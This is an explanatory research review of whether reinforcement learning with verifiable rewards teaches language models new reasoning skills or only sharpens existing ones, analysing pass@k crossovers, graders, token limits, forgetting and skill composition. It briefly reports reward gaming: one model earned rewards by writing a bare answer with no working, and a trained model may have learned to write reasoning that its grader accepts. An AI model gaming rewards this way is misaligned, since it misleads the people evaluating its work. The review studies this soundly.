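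Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 independent attempts at a problem, its pass rate is below about 1 in 2,700, with 95% confidence. If training then makes the model solve the problem every time, the output shift must be at least 11.4 bits. This could still be sharpening, if the model's earlier successes were too rare for the test to catch. Ruling out pass rates above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million failed attempts at the problem.

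## When a pass-at-k comparison can be trusted

A base model can look weaker than it is when given too few attempts, and stronger when given a large number. A model that answered AIME problems with random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would answer about 64% of them correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Correct guesses also make the bit count too low. If a model reasons its way to an answer once in 100,000 attempts, making it do so every time takes about 17 bits. If it also guesses the answer once in 1,000 attempts, the estimate based on its pass rate drops to about 10 bits.

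### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on a set of probability questions that have only 30 different answers. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every question within 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes *Cover@τ*, the share of problems on which a model's pass rate is at least τ. On questions that differed from those in training, the base model was well ahead of the trained models on pass@k at large k, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply when τ rose to 2.5%.

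The threshold is useful only if it is higher than the guessing rate. A model that picks uniformly among 30 answers has a pass rate of 3.3% on every question, so it would get a perfect score at τ = 2.5%. A higher threshold excludes the guesses, but it also excludes sound solutions that the model finds once in 200 attempts. Researchers need to see those solutions to recognise sharpening, so Cover@τ is a good measure of reliability but doesn't show well which problems a base model can solve.

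Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, keep the rare solutions and check the reasoning instead. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before its answer, are both correct. In one AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. CoT-Pass@K excludes this attempt, which ordinary pass@k counts as a success.

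Checking thousands of solutions by hand would be impractical, so Wen and colleagues used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the grader. It checked each solution three times for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and gave a yes or no verdict each time. The researchers calculated the score under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, a majority or all of its verdicts were yes.

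They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one or overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The stricter measure made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could solve most of those problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts. It also showed no clear gap on AIME between a distilled model with 7 billion weights and its reinforcement-learning version.

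How much this proves depends on the grader, which can accept flawed solutions or reject sound ones. Accepting flawed solutions helps the model that guesses more. If the base model reaches the right answer to a problem by faulty reasoning 100 times, and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of such solutions, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Such mistakes would shrink the gap between the models, so they can't explain why it persists.

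However, the grader could create a gap by rejecting sound solutions. It is instructed to treat missing steps as errors, so it might reject a terse solution even if the idea is right. Wen and colleagues inspected problems on which the base model had a few right answers but no accepted solution, and they agreed with the rejections. But they give examples rather than an error rate, and they call the grader "not infallible". Grading three times catches random errors but not consistent ones. Wen and colleagues also concede that the trained model may only have learned to write reasoning that this grader accepts.

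Code avoids most of this difficulty because a program rarely passes its unit tests by luck. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its base model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. But with other models, Yue and colleagues found more programming problems that only the base model could solve than ones that only the trained model could, so guessing can't account for every crossover.

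### Telling a crossover from chance

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of pass@k, and two curves can easily cross by accident. Separate error bars at each k are not enough to show that a crossover is real, because a crossover means that one model leads at one k and the other leads at a different k. The errors at different k are also not independent. Pass@10 and pass@11, for example, have nearly the same errors because they are computed from the same attempts.

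Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, treats the whole curve as one object:

1. For each problem, subtract the base model's pass@k from the trained model's at every k. The average over all problems is the difference curve.
2. Multiply each problem's deviation from that average by a random number, using the same number at every k, and combine the results into a simulated error curve.
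3. Repeat this 4,000 times and find a band around the difference curve wide enough to cover 95% of the simulated errors at every k simultaneously.
4. Accept a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

Yang applied this test to nine public models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Yue and colleagues had analysed four of them. All four appeared to fall behind their base models between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one passed the test, by less than 0.1 percentage points. It no longer passed after a correction for running several tests. The other crossovers may still be real. For one of the nine models, Yang estimated that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would confirm a real crossover of the expected size only 14% of the time.

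For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and gave each model 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Crossover confirmed; first falls behind at 11 to 61 attempts |
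| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Crossover confirmed; first falls behind at 12 to 63 attempts |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No loss confirmed |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No loss confirmed |

Yang calls the problems new because they don't overlap with DeepScaleR's training set or the study's other problems. But they come from older public collections, such as AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, so the base models may have seen them in pretraining. The result also doesn't show that larger models never fall behind. The four models differ in training as well as size, and the 7-billion-weight models might still fall behind after more than 128 attempts.

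Yang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in five ways and tested the resulting models on 3,000 further problems. Four runs used reinforcement learning for 100 updates, with different group sizes or a weaker divergence penalty. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions to 1,405 problems. Every model got 256 attempts at each problem, and 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

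All four reinforcement-learning models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned model had a statistically secure lead over the base model at every k and was 24 problems ahead at 4,096 attempts. The reinforcement-learning models' losses are less certain, because the test confirmed a crossover for only one of the four runs, and at 4,096 attempts the uncertainty bands for all four included zero. The agreement among the four runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four models came from the same base and Yang compared them with the same base-model answers.

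The experiment doesn't show exactly why the two kinds of training differed. The fine-tuned model had the extra information in worked solutions, but its pass@1 also improved less, by about 12 points compared with 23 for the reinforcement-learning run with groups of eight. Comparing the models at equal pass@1 would help show whether reinforcement learning itself loses more problems or lost more here because it changed the model further.

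### Answers that hit the token limit

The result can also depend on how many tokens the models may generate. A model that runs out of tokens before giving an answer fails the attempt, and base models often ramble more than trained ones. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Result |
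|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossover |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Curves cross, but chance could explain it |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Crossover confirmed |

Here, a tight token limit hid the crossover by lowering the base model's scores. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens instead hurt the trained models more. It cut off 61% to 82% of their answers, compared with 50% of the base model's, and made them look worse than the base model at every k. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the trained models did better than the base model on the first attempt.

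Raising the token limit doesn't always help a model finish its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens and 77% within 32,000. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning finished nearly all of theirs and stayed far ahead at up to 128 attempts. Part of that lead must come from learning to stop, which isn't evidence of better mathematics.

### Equal problems with opposite outcomes

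*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* attributes crossovers to the trained model becoming reliable on some problems and worse on others, as in the earlier two-problem example. Yang found a clear case in two AIME 2024 problems. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B solved one 105 times and never solved the other. When Yang split ProRL-1.5B's attempts into halves, it had 53 and 52 successes on the first problem and none in either half on the second, so luck in sampling can't explain the difference.

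Yang's explanation depends on how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. Two problems can have the same pass rate even though the model makes many different errors on one and mostly repeats the same error on the other. Training that makes common outputs more common will strengthen the repeated error. In the runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, and its most common answer made up 51% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model gave only 4.0 to 4.4 different answers, and the most common one made up 83% to 85% of attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 8.6 and 69%.

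DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 of the 1,060 problems that the base model had solved at least once. On these problems the trained models nearly always finished and gave an answer, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had missed. The models had settled on a wrong answer, as in a problem about the volume left after removing the eight corners of a cube. Subtracting eight equal corners gives 89/125, but neighbouring corners overlap, and the correct volume is 179/250. The trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In the reasoning that Yang reproduces, the model identified the overlap but then dismissed it.

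Yang also gave ProRL-1.5B the opening of a correct solution written by the base model and let it continue. On nine such problems, it never reached the right answer when given up to 128 tokens. With 4,096 tokens it succeeded in 17% of attempts, but most of those successes came from a single problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model tends toward the wrong answer at many points in its reasoning, not only at the start.

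Some of the 33 losses are probably due to chance. If the base model's pass rate on a problem is 1/128, it would fail all of a second set of 128 attempts 37% of the time, even with no training in between. More attempts can distinguish bad luck from a real loss. In an earlier test at 16,000 tokens, ProRL-1.5B had lost 22 problems and still had not solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each.

Yang reports that removing the lost problems makes every crossover disappear. This must happen at the largest k, where the difference between the models is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total. Unlike the repeated wrong answers, the finding therefore adds no evidence about the cause.

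### Forgetting is not the opposite of learning

The same arithmetic shows that a crossover is weak evidence about whether training taught the model anything. DeepScaleR-1.5B's deficit of 2.0 points at 128 attempts is a net loss of 21 problems, because it lost 33 and gained 12. A model that lost 21 and gained none would have the same deficit. Evidence of learning has to come from the 12 gains, since the 33 losses are evidence only about forgetting.

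Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tried to prevent the forgetting directly. Zhou expected the losses to fall on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92.3% of training groups of eight attempts contain no success to reward. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the weights, so the model can lose the rare solution before training rewards it.

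Zhou's remedy was to sample eight answers to each problem from the base model. If at least one was correct, training went ahead as usual. If none was, the reward had no effect on that problem and a penalty kept the model close to its original answers. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training raised pass@1 on olympiad problems from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. With the remedy, pass@1 reached 29.0% and pass@256 73.0%. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, the remedy reduced the average number of lost boundary problems from 654 to 91.

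If these results hold up, they support treating forgetting as a separate process, since preventing it turned a small deficit at 256 attempts into a lead. But the figures need replication. Zhou reports that ordinary training lost 201 problems in total across all difficulty levels, which can't be right if 654 were lost at one level. Zhou's average scores after ordinary training also match, to the decimal, those Yue and colleagues reported after 150 steps on the same collection, although Zhou's runs lasted 1,000 updates.

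Zhou's simplified theory assumes that a problem's outcome after training depends on whether its base pass rate is above or below a threshold. Yang's two AIME problems had the same observed pass rate but opposite outcomes, so a threshold can't fully explain them. The two explanations are compatible. A rare solution is more likely to be lost if training seldom rewards it, and also if a common wrong answer can replace it.

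### Stable internal signals

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion when a trained model keeps all its coverage. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) used grade-school problems from GSM8K to test 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from its reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They describe the rise in pass@256 as "proving the knowledge was already there".

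The rise in pass@256 can't prove sharpening, because pass@256 can go up either when very rare solutions become less rare or when the model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The starting value of 94.5% is better evidence, since it shows that the model could already reach a correct answer to most of the problems. But the earliest version tested had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the comparison leaves out the model as it was before training.

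The rise may also be chance. Bangera and Gupta's description of their method suggests that the test with 256 attempts per problem used 128 problems. If so, the number solved rose from 121 to 124. Even if the later version gained three problems and lost none, chance alone would produce a difference at least that lopsided a quarter of the time.

Bangera and Gupta also used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to tell the altered solutions from the originals. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random altered solution above a random original, where 0.5 is chance. When the mistake was an added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 versions, a spread that sampling error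 could explain. Scores were similarly stable for swapped operators and rescaled results.

A stable score could also mean that the probes couldn't detect change, so Bangera and Gupta also trained probes to tell early versions of the model from late ones. These probes scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not how it represents errors internally.

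That conclusion is reasonable for planted arithmetic slips in one small model, and Bangera and Gupta limit their claims to that setting, although their title is broader. It doesn't show that the model learned nothing. A student can learn a new method for solving equations without getting better at noticing that someone has added 3 to a number. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. And since the model gained only 3.3 points on the first attempt, there may have been little internal change to find.

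The control with early and late versions shows that the probes can detect some kinds of change, but not that they would detect a new skill. To test this, one could run the same probes while deliberately teaching a model an unfamiliar operation. If the scores stayed flat, flat scores elsewhere would be no evidence of sharpening.

### Designing a better comparison

A sound comparison needs many problems, and they should be new so that the model is less likely to have memorized the answers. Competitions produce only a few dozen new problems a year, but programs can generate many more. Dragoi and colleagues used two collections of generated problems, OMEGA and Reasoning Gym. The answers should also be hard to guess, or the researchers should estimate how often guessing succeeds.

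Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair, since a chat template can sharply lower a base model's score. Testing each model with several prompts and reporting all the results shows whether the conclusion depends on the prompt. Yang recommends reporting how many answers each model fails to finish and checking whether a higher token limit changes the result.

For each problem, researchers should report whether both models, only the base model, only the trained model, or neither solved it. A second, independent set of attempts by the base model would be a useful control because it would show how many problems appear to be gained or lost even when the model hasn't changed.

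Extra computing power usually helps more when used for more problems than for more attempts at each. In one of Yang's simulations, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each had an 88% chance of detecting a real loss, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each, which is the same total number of attempts. But the number of attempts per problem still has to reach the k in the claim. When Yang used 256 attempts per problem to predict the results at 4,096, the best estimates had the wrong sign for two of the five trained models, including the fine-tuned one.

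Yang's bands account for the choice of problems and the randomness of sampling, but not for the randomness of training. Another run with a different random seed might lose different problems, or fewer. It takes several runs of the same recipe, as in Zhou's experiment, to tell whether a crossover comes from the training method or from one particular run.

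## Whether reinforcement learning can build a skill the base model lacks

A pass@k comparison measures what the base model can reach by sampling. Reinforcement learning samples from the base model only at the start. After each update, the answers come from a slightly different model, which may often succeed where the base model almost never did. Many small improvements could therefore add up to a skill that would not have been found by sampling the base model any feasible number of times.

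### Small steps that add up

Suppose a skill takes ten steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right with probability 0.1. It then completes all ten once in ten billion attempts, and making it succeed every time takes an output shift of about 33 bits.

Now suppose a trainer rewards the model for the first step alone. About one attempt in ten succeeds, and making that step reliable takes about 3.3 bits. The trainer then rewards getting the first two steps right. Since the first is now reliable, about one attempt in ten succeeds again. After ten such stages, the model can complete the whole sequence. Finding one success at every stage takes about 100 attempts in total, though making each step reliable takes more. At a pass rate of 0.1, a reward carries 0.47 bits on average, so 100 rewards can carry about 47 bits, which is enough to pick out one sequence in ten billion.

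Every stage looks like elicitation, because comparing each saved version of the model with the one before it shows only sharpening. Yet comparing the last version with the first reveals a skill that the first could not have shown in any practical number of attempts. Both findings are correct, and whether the training counts as elicitation or teaching depends on which version the tester takes as the base model.

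The argument breaks down if the only reward is for completing all ten steps. A run of 5.3 million episodes, as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had, would then have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of seeing even one success. The trainer has to reward intermediate steps, or supply easier tasks in an order that keeps the next one within reach. (A large, mixed set of problems may contain such an order by accident.)

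Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, found that when they rewarded only final answers in competition mathematics, training rarely led to solutions of hard problems that the base model had never solved in many attempts. Rewarding progress partway through an answer led to more solutions of hard problems.

The early successes also have to come from real solutions rather than lucky guesses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem on which a model earned rewards by writing the answer, 40, with no working. After 58 steps of training on that problem alone, the model's average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the successes when real solutions are rare, so this danger is greatest on the problems that would extend the model's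 abilities most.

### Combining skills the model already has

Researchers can test staged learning by teaching a model separate skills and then rewarding it for combining them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with 25 functions that change a string of characters, for instance by reordering or filtering it, and gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed, so the model had to learn what each name meant.

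In the next stage the definitions stayed hidden, and the model trained on either single functions or nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). Some runs used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right output. Others used *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate only its own correct answers. The table shows scores on functions left out of this stage of training.

| Training in the second stage | Pairs of functions | Three nested functions |
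|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | Never above 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% to 30% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions also raised the score on four nested functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill. Its scores on problems combining three functions don't prove this, because it solved about 5% of those problems before training. If every problem had a 5% pass rate, the model would already have solved about half of them within 14 attempts, and raising the average to 30% would require shifting its outputs by only about 0.5 bits per problem. The better evidence is that pass@k also rose substantially on harder combinations, where it had been near zero.

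However, Llama's pretraining data presumably included nested function calls. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that this makes it hard to tell whether the model gained a new ability to combine functions or strengthened an old one.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string pairs raised accuracy on three-level Countdown problems to 35%, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. They take this as a sign that the model had learned a general skill. But string problems contain almost no information about Countdown, and the same kind of transfer was evidence of elicitation when password-locked models regained their coding ability after training on mathematics. Counting bits doesn't help much here either,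 because the rule "work out the inner function, then apply the outer one to the result" fits into a sentence and would take few bits to teach or to elicit.

### When combining fails

Training on separate skills is usually not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed two of the skills together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training on separate skills gave the models no reason to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on individual skills could be insufficient for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the individual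 skills too.

Even rewards for combining skills don't always work. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on chains of three to five small algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, but didn't help at all without them, even though the model could do the individual parts. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

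The order of the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began their reward training with pairs, whereas *Select and Improve* began with at least three parts. A model that almost never completes three parts has almost no successes to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports what looks like the same obstacle with strings and four nested functions. With direct reinforcement learning, accuracy was still below 3% after 80 million tokens. A model first trained on demonstrations of combined functions started reinforcement learning at about 40% and reached about 50% by 40 million tokens, so most of the gain came from the demonstrations.

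*Composition-RL* (2026) trained larger models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on two-part problems made by joining pairs of ordinary ones. The smallest model then solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. The largest solved 78%, compared with 58%. Since the models could already solve many three-part problems without the two-part training, the result is evidence more of greater reliability than of a new ability.

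A combination's difficulty depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The model learned solutions that split the work evenly between two smaller calculations before it learned long chains in which each calculation depended on another. It remained unreliable on some lopsided structures even though they had no more levels than others it had mastered. A trainer who orders tasks only by length may therefore introduce a jump in difficulty that the model can't overcome.

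### Models with a known history

A stronger test controls all of the model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples from one difficulty range. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right, which mostly rules out lucky guesses.

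| Operations in the test problem | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Nearly perfect | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | Above zero | Higher pass@128 after training on 11 to 14 operations |
| 15 to 20 | Near zero | Higher pass@128 after training on 11 to 14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. The intermediate stage used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved. Practice on these also helped with longer problems that the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training problems should be neither too easy nor too hard, and suggest choosing new ones as the model improves. They also suggest that Yue and colleagues saw only sharpening partly because pretraining covers standard mathematics and coding problems so well.

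Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a grammar that let them check every step their model took. It has 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one or more short strings. They pretrained a 12-layer network on random sequences of expansions and contractions that applied one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for contracting a long string to the right single symbol. Answers were limited to 256 tokens. A solution that applied one rule at a time would just fit on the easiest of five levels, but was too long on the other four.

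With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 problems at the easiest level, then 3, 1, 0 and 0 at the four harder levels. After reinforcement learning, the network could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The base model had failed all 32,768 attempts on the 32 problems at those two levels, so its average pass rate on them was below about 1 in 11,000, with 95% confidence. Making the network solve them every time would therefore require shifting its output by at least 13 bits per problem on average.

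The trained network succeeded by developing shortcuts. For example, given rules that contract "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", it learned to turn "bae" into "a" in one step. Early in training, its successful answers mostly applied single rules. Shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single rules by about iteration 12,500. This is a small example of the staged argument, since the network became better at the separate steps before it merged them. Each shortcut is a small new combination of stored rules, since the grammar has roughly 40 rules and specifying a pair of them takes about 11 bits.

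Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It produced plenty of shortcuts too, but most were invalid. A successful answer may contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole answer. Reinforcement learning also makes failed answers less likely, where invalid steps are more common.

The result is less dramatic than the zeros suggest, because the base model may have failed some problems when it reached the length limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved more of the hard problems by the slow route. The model could already contract strings, and the new skill is taking shortcuts.

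Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the operations unfamiliar names and taught the model only simplifications that removed one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits for which that method was short enough, but rarely solved those for which it was too long, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. It also applied one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although its training had never included or required it. But that shortcut is a standard fact of logic, and Qwen3-4B may have recognised the operation behind the unfamiliar name. The grammar experiment is clearer evidence because its network had no other training.

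### Problems gained and problems lost

The evidence from ordinary mathematics is less clear. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had missed. But when Yang compared their model with its base, the trained model failed on 33 problems the base had solved. Its overall deficit implies that it gained only about 11.

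Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked such gains and losses through training in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes and tested it on 976 others. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the test problems. The table sorts the gained and lost problems by how often the model that solved each one got it right.

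| Correct answers in 256 attempts | Gained after 2 passes | Gained after 20 passes | Lost after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 21 | 61 |
| 2 to 4 | 24 | 14 | 59 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 3 | 32 |
| Total | 70 | 38 | 152 |

Many of the gains rest on a single correct answer. If a model's pass rate hasn't changed and it succeeds once across two sets of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either set. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that an unchanged model would have about a 3% chance of five successes in the later set and none in the earlier one. Only three gains at either point meet that standard.

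They didn't run the base model a second time to measure how many problems it would gain by chance. Their figures still allow a rough estimate, because an unchanged model should gain about as many problems by chance as it loses. The base model solved at least 61 problems exactly once. By the same calculation as for Yang's losses, it would miss about 37% of these, or 22, by chance in a second set of attempts, and would solve about as many new ones. That is just under a third of the 70 early gains, but more than half of the 38 at the end. The true number could be higher, since the base model may also have solved exactly once some problems that weren't lost in training. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because a model that solves a problem five times in 256 attempts would fail every attempt in a second set less than 1% of the time.

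Even a real gain may come from sharpening solutions that the base model already produces, but too rarely to show up in 256 attempts. Raising the success rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 would produce about five successes in 256 attempts, where before there were often none, and would require shifting the model's output distribution by only 0.04 bits.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to *overtraining*. Each problem gets eight attempts per pass. A problem with one success has an estimated pass rate of 1/8, which already makes its pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model fails other problems it could have solved. They therefore trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. On two harder test sets, this raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas ordinary training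 lowered it.

The usual policy gradient doesn't update the model when every attempt in a group fails, but this version gave each wrong answer a score of −1, which makes that answer less likely and moves probability to others. Such training never rewards a correct solution, so the rewards can't have singled one out. More likely, the training raised the probability of rare answers that the model could already give. The base model can also solve some of these problems. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will still fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time.

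Chen, Zheng and colleagues then built a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests, the change was between zero and 0.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run. The method mainly prevents losses, and the evidence that it extends the model's abilities is weak.

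### Features that appear during training

Researchers have also looked for new skills in the model's internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks that activity into thousands of features, each active on only some kinds of text. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training one with 24,576 features on a model that had finished reinforcement learning. The researchers then applied it to 29 saved versions of the model from steps 2 to 58 of the same run, and scored each feature by how much more it responded to words associated with reasoning than to other words.

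Thirteen features scored near zero in the first few versions and clearly above zero by the end. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is", another to "we can write" before a new equation, and others to openings such as "Identify the condition" or verbs such as "test" and "using". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* concludes that reinforcement learning seems to have built these behaviours from scratch, and that the result rules out mere reweighting.

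The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion. A feature the model already had could score near zero if the model rarely wrote the relevant phrase, or if the feature responded equally to other words. The base model scored 65% on MATH-500, so it must have been able to state a final answer. The earliest version measured had already been trained for two steps, though these probably changed little. The researchers chose the 13 features from more than 24,000 because their scores rose, so some may have risen by chance.

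A sparse autoencoder trained on the final model can also miss features in the base model, because it finds the features that best describe the final model and the base model might represent the same thing slightly differently. A fairer test would feed the trained model's answers to the base model and record whether the features activate. If they do, the base model already had them and training changed only how often it writes such text. If they don't, researchers could repeat the search with a sparse autoencoder trained on both models before concluding that the base model lacked the features.

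The number of new features is also a poor guide to new skill. In the same research, training only on problems that the base model had failed to solve in eight attempts produced 35 features that appeared at no other difficulty level, while training on medium-difficulty problems produced 4 such features. But the model trained on the hard problems averaged 31.9% on five mathematics tests, lower than the 38.1% average of the model trained on medium problems.

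### Teaching by self-play

Board games are the clearest case of reinforcement learning building a skill the starting model lacked. In a blog post about their experiments, Yuan and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch. Suppose that beating an expert takes 100 good moves, and that a player choosing at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is about 1 in 2^564, so no feasible amount of sampling from the starting network would have revealed the skill.

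The opponent improves along with the player, so the game supplies the sequence of tasks that the staged argument requires, and nobody has to design it.

AlphaZero therefore refutes any general claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the starting model already does, but language models may not learn in the same way. In self-play, a weak player can still win against another weak player and learn from the result. A language model that never finds a proof gets no reward to learn from, unless someone supplies easier theorems or rewards partial progress. Language models also start with many habits from pretraining, and strengthening one of those is often the quickest way to get a reward.

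### Dividing the credit with pretraining

By late 2026, AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These proofs show what the finished systems can do, but not which stage of training gave them the ability. To find out, researchers would have to test the pretrained model with the same tools, checks and number of attempts as the finished one, and repeat the test after each stage in between. They would also need to know how much related mathematics the pretraining data contained.

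Zhang and colleagues added *mid-training* to their small models between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Mid-training is an extra round of next-token prediction on problems near the limit of the model's ability. With the total computing budget fixed, this combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Training on text can therefore supply some of what reinforcement learning would otherwise have to, with less computation.

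Another experiment varied how often pretraining included simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as teachers and schools instead of animals and zoos. Reinforcement learning then used harder problems in both settings. If pretraining had included almost no examples of the new setting, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to it. If at least 1% of the examples came from that setting, pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The gain from the same reinforcement learning therefore depended on a small amount of pretraining text, and neither stage accounts for a fixed share of the final skill.
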